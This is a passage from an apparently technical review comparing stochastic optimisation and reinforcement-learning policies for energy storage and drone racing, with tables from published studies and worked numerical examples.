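Powell names *Tutorial on Stochastic Optimization in Energy* (Powell and Meisel, 2016) as the exception. It tests five versions of one energy-storage problem. Each of the four classes did best on one of the first four versions, and a hybrid did best on the fifth. *A Unified Modeling and Algorithmic Framework for Optimization under Uncertainty* (Powell, 2018), a set of lecture slides, lists the conditions, where "stationary" means that the same statistical pattern holds at all times.

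| Version | Prices and wind | Pattern over time | Forecasts | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very noisy prices with extreme spikes | Stationary | Not specified | Two price thresholds (PFA) |
| 2 | Random, without extreme spikes | Stationary | Not specified | Plan with tuned limits on storage (CFA) |
| 3 | Moderately random | Demand varies over time | Inaccurate for wind | Value function (VFA) |
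| 4 | Little noise | Not specified | Accurate | Deterministic lookahead (DLA) |
| 5 | Random | Varies over time | Noisy | Lookahead with a tuned parameter (hybrid) |

It makes sense that the threshold rule did well on stationary data, because one pair of thresholds can work all day. If the pattern changes with the hour, the rule may need a pair for each hour, or 48 parameters in all. Powell notes that two parameters are much easier to tune than a set that varies with time.

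Extreme spikes probably also hurt methods that estimate values. Suppose an operator estimates that a stored megawatt-hour is worth \$50 and updates the estimate with a step size of 0.1. One sale at \$1,000 raises the estimate to \$145, and the operator then rejects ordinary prices until the estimate falls. A value function has many such estimates, each based on only a few spikes, whereas two thresholds tuned over long simulations reflect all the spikes.

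The value function in version 3 has a separate concave curve for each period, so it can follow a daily pattern in demand without a forecast. Leaving the wind forecast out of the state keeps the value function simple and loses little when the forecast is inaccurate.

A small example shows how much forecast quality matters to a deterministic lookahead. A battery holds one megawatt-hour, which the operator must sell at five o'clock or at seven. The price at five is always \$80. At seven it is \$120 on half the days and \$50 on the rest. With a perfect forecast, the operator sells at the better time every day and averages \$100. The best rule without a forecast is to wait until seven, which averages \$85. If the forecast is right on a fraction $q$ of days and the lookahead treats it as certain, the average is $65 + 35q$ dollars. The lookahead therefore beats the rule only if the forecast is right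 on more than 57% of days. It averages \$96.50 if the forecast is right on 90% of days and \$82.50 if it is right on half of them.

The fifth version has a daily pattern, which favours planning, but its forecasts are noisy, so it is unwise to trust the plan completely. A tuned storage lookahead, of the kind Ghadimi and Powell later studied in more detail, did best on this version.

Powell and Meisel designed the versions to bring out the strengths of each class. Their result shows that no class is always best, but not how often each would win on problems that weren't chosen for this purpose. The CFA policy that won version 2 optimises over several future periods and keeps the planned storage between tuned limits, and the slides describe it as a hybrid with a lookahead. The threshold rule is therefore the only pure policy-search method that won. The scores are shares of the profit under perfect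 foresight, so they don't count the computing that each policy needs.

### Fitting values and tuning them

Jiang, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *A Comparison of Approximate Dynamic Programming Techniques on Benchmark Energy Storage Problems*, compared policies with the best possible one. (This is not the Jiang who studied planning horizons.) They used 17 problems in which a battery, a wind farm and the grid serve a known demand for 100 periods. They rounded the storage level, wind and price to a limited set of values. Thirteen of the problems have about 9,000 states per period, few enough to solve exactly by working backwards from the last period. Every method learned in the same simulated problem it was tested in, so none had to work with a wrong model.

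Four of the methods fitted a general-purpose statistical model to simulated values, improved the policy, and repeated. The best, support vector regression, reached about 90% of the optimal profit, and the other three often did much worse. A fifth method stored a separate value for each state and used the fact that having more stored energy never lowers a state's value. It did about as well as support vector regression. Jiang and colleagues found 90% discouraging for such a simple problem.

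An earlier algorithm by Salas and Powell reached 98% to 99%. It was the most specialised method because it used a backward pass designed for this application and the fact that each extra unit of stored energy is worth less than the last.

Computing limits affected these results. The general-purpose methods needed a slow grid search to find each decision, so they could use only about an eighth of the states and ten rounds of improvement. The method that used monotonicity ran five million iterations in two days. The general-purpose methods might have done better with more computing, but how much better is unknown.

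The closest comparison to one between lookahead and policy search keeps the policy's formula fixed and changes only how its weights are set. *Least squares policy iteration with instrumental variables vs. direct policy search* (Moazeni, Scott and Powell, 2019) makes this comparison on 20 storage problems built from real data on wind, prices and demand. Decisions are 15 minutes apart, and finding the optimal policy took about two weeks of computing for each problem. Every policy compared, apart from one simple rule, chooses the decision that maximizes immediate profit plus a weighted sum of features of the resulting state. The features are products of pairs of state variables, such as storage times price.

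One approach sets the weights so that the sum estimates the value of the state. The basic version minimises the squared gap between the two sides of Bellman's equation. Each sample includes only one random next state, so part of the gap is due to chance. The fit can reduce this part by making the value function too flat, which tends to undervalue stored energy. A statistical correction called instrumental variables removes this bias. The other approach searches for the weights that give the highest simulated profit, without trying to estimate values.

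The search averaged 91.8% of the optimal profit and never fell below 70% on the first 16 problems. Moazeni and colleagues don't report a minimum for the last four, in which the operator only trades with the grid and the state includes the time of day. The corrected value-fitting method reached 60% to 80%, and the basic version did much worse. Jiang and colleagues report the same ranking, but they took it from a working paper by Scott and Powell that appears to be an early version of this study, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

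The search was also an easier problem. Three state variables give six products, but only the three that involve storage can affect the decision, because the others add the same amount whatever the operator does. The search tuned only two or three weights, while value fitting had to estimate a weight for every product.

Fitting can also give poor estimates at the storage levels where most buying decisions are made. Suppose the first stored unit of energy is worth \$50, the second \$40, the third \$10 and the fourth nothing. A straight line fitted to the total value at all five storage levels has a slope of \$25 per unit. An operator who follows it refuses to buy at \$30 even when the battery is empty and the next unit is worth \$50. If the battery is usually empty when cheap power is available, tuning the slope to increase profit raises it towards \$50.

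Fitting the values only where the battery is likely to be gave worse policies when Jiang and colleagues tried it on a simple version of the problem, in which storage is the only state variable. Sampling all states equally gave policies that were 90% to 95% optimal, while sampling states as often as the optimal policy visits them gave 40% to 70%. The optimal policy almost never visits some states, so the fit was very poor there, and the policies often swung back and forth from one round of improvement to the next. Such sampling is also rarely possible in practice, because it requires knowing the optimal policy.

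The short time steps in the study by Moazeni and colleagues make value fitting harder still. They used a discount factor of 0.999 per 15-minute step, because policies with 0.99 or less were too short-sighted to store energy for long. At 0.999, one decision affects only a tiny part of the total value. Under Singh and Yee's bound, value estimates within 0.05% of optimal everywhere could in the worst case lead to a policy that loses nearly all of the optimal value. The bound is far too pessimistic for a battery, but small errors can still easily outweigh the differences between decisions.

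The search doesn't seem to have done better because it used far more simulation. Value fitting used 30 rounds of 5,000 samples, or 150,000 in all. The search was allowed to simulate 50 policies. If each run lasted until rewards counted for only 1% as much as the first, it would take about 4,600 periods, or 230,000 simulated decisions across all 50 runs. The comparison is rough, but the two amounts are similar.

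The result has two limits. First, the search works only when there are few parameters. In the 100-period problems of Jiang and colleagues, giving each period its own weights would turn three weights into 300. Moazeni and colleagues suggest fitting the weights first and then tuning them, as Powell also advises. Second, neither study included a policy that plans several periods ahead, so they show that tuning can beat value fitting but not whether it can beat a direct lookahead. Jiang and colleagues concluded that none of the methods they examined worked reliably in a way that would extend to more complex problems.

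### When one side knows the whole day

*Comparative Analysis of Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning Methods for Energy Storage* (Ginzburg-Ganz, Segev and colleagues, 2025) compares traditional planning with neural networks trained by trial and error. A battery, solar panels and the grid supply a load for 24 hours. Each extra unit of grid power costs more than the last, so the battery saves money by evening out purchases. The study covers three versions of the problem, one in which the battery loses no energy, one in which it does, and one in which the power line loses energy too.

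A different planning method solves each version. The first uses a shortest-path search over possible energy levels, the second uses Pontryagin's minimum principle, a classical condition for optimal control, and the third uses dynamic programming. The three learning programs are standard algorithms known as PPO, SAC and TD3. These are the average daily costs over 100 test days, in dollars on the study's normalised scale:

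| Version | Planning | PPO | SAC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect battery | 712 | 2,428 | 1,935 | 2,787 |
| Battery with losses | 706 | 748 | 2,281 | 748 |
| Losses in battery and line | 773 | 1,165 | 1,294 | 2,780 |

Planning did better every time, but it was given the physical model and the whole day's load in advance. The learned policies were given only the battery's charge, the hour and the present load. Part of the gap therefore comes from foresight that no policy could have had. In a closely related paper, *Comparing Traditional and Reinforcement-Learning Methods for Energy Storage Control*, Ginzburg, Segev and colleagues (2025) state that the two kinds of method solve different problems. The planner finds the cheapest path for one known load, while the learner looks for a policy that does well on average over many loads.

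Foresight probably explains only part of the gap, though. In the first version, the learned policies cost 2.7 to 3.9 times as much as the plan, even though its battery has the simplest physics. With losses added, two of the three came within 6% of the plan. Ginzburg-Ganz and colleagues argue that learning copes well with uncertainty inside the battery because the program can observe the results of its own actions. That could explain why losses do little harm, but it's hard to see why adding them would cut the cost by more than two thirds. Poor training in the first version seems a likelier explanation.

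Two other results call for caution. In the second version, PPO and TD3 have the same average cost and variance to two decimal places. Two different algorithms would rarely match this closely unless they had learned the same behaviour, perhaps a very simple one. The planner's cost is slightly lower with a lossy battery than with a perfect one, although losses shouldn't help. The shortest-path search rounds energy to a grid, so its answer may not be quite optimal.

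For the third version, Ginzburg-Ganz and colleagues blame the line losses, saying these depend on a load that the learner's state doesn't fully include. But by their own definition the state includes the present load, and the losses depend only on that load and the battery's power. The state does leave out the future load, but it does so in all three versions.

The cost with the battery left idle would have been a useful benchmark, because without it we can't tell whether the worst learned policies did better than no battery. Suppose the load is 2 units in one hour and 4 in the next, and each hour's cost is the square of the grid power. Without a battery, the total cost is $4 + 16 = 20$. A battery that evens out the purchases lowers it to $9 + 9 = 18$, but one that shifts two units of purchases from the first hour to the second raises it to $0 + 36 = 36$.

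A fairer test would give both sides the same information, for example by comparing the learned policies with a model predictive controller that has to forecast the load. It would also count computation, which the costs in the table leave out. Ginzburg-Ganz and colleagues say that learning takes more computation than the traditional methods.

Ginzburg and colleagues see an advantage in learning because one policy could serve many households, whereas a planner has to solve each case separately. Ginzburg-Ganz and colleagues conclude, however, that a policy learned without a model needs retraining for each new scenario, which removes much of this advantage.

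Reinforcement learning has matched stochastic dynamic programming in at least one comparison. Ginzburg and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Lee and colleagues on the fuel economy of hybrid cars, in which strategies based on reinforcement learning reached the same optimum in simulation.

### Racing drones

Drone racing is the best-known case in which a learned policy beat planning on a real machine. In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023), a neural network trained by reinforcement learning outperformed controllers based on optimal control. It flew a real drone at up to 108 kilometres per hour after minutes of training on an ordinary workstation.

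The researchers attribute the network's advantage to its having a better objective, rather than to better optimisation of the same one. The optimal-control approach first plans a path through the gates and then uses a controller to follow it, whereas the network was trained directly on the race. Suppose a gust pushes a drone 3 metres to the side of its planned path, and the next gate is 4 metres straight ahead along that path. Returning to the path before flying on takes 7 metres, while flying diagonally to the gate takes 5. A controller rewarded for staying near the path will tend to return to it even when that slows the drone down.

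The network also handled model error better because it trained on randomised simulations. Ferede and colleagues later found this randomisation essential for their own racing drones.

The race compared two complete designs that differed in both their objectives and their treatment of uncertainty, so it doesn't show that planning would lose if the planner had the same objective and allowed for the same errors. Such a planner would have to solve a much harder problem in the fraction of a second before each command, whereas the network did most of its computing before the race.

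The 2026 experiments by Chang and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of planning. In them, the same short search helped one learning program and harmed another.
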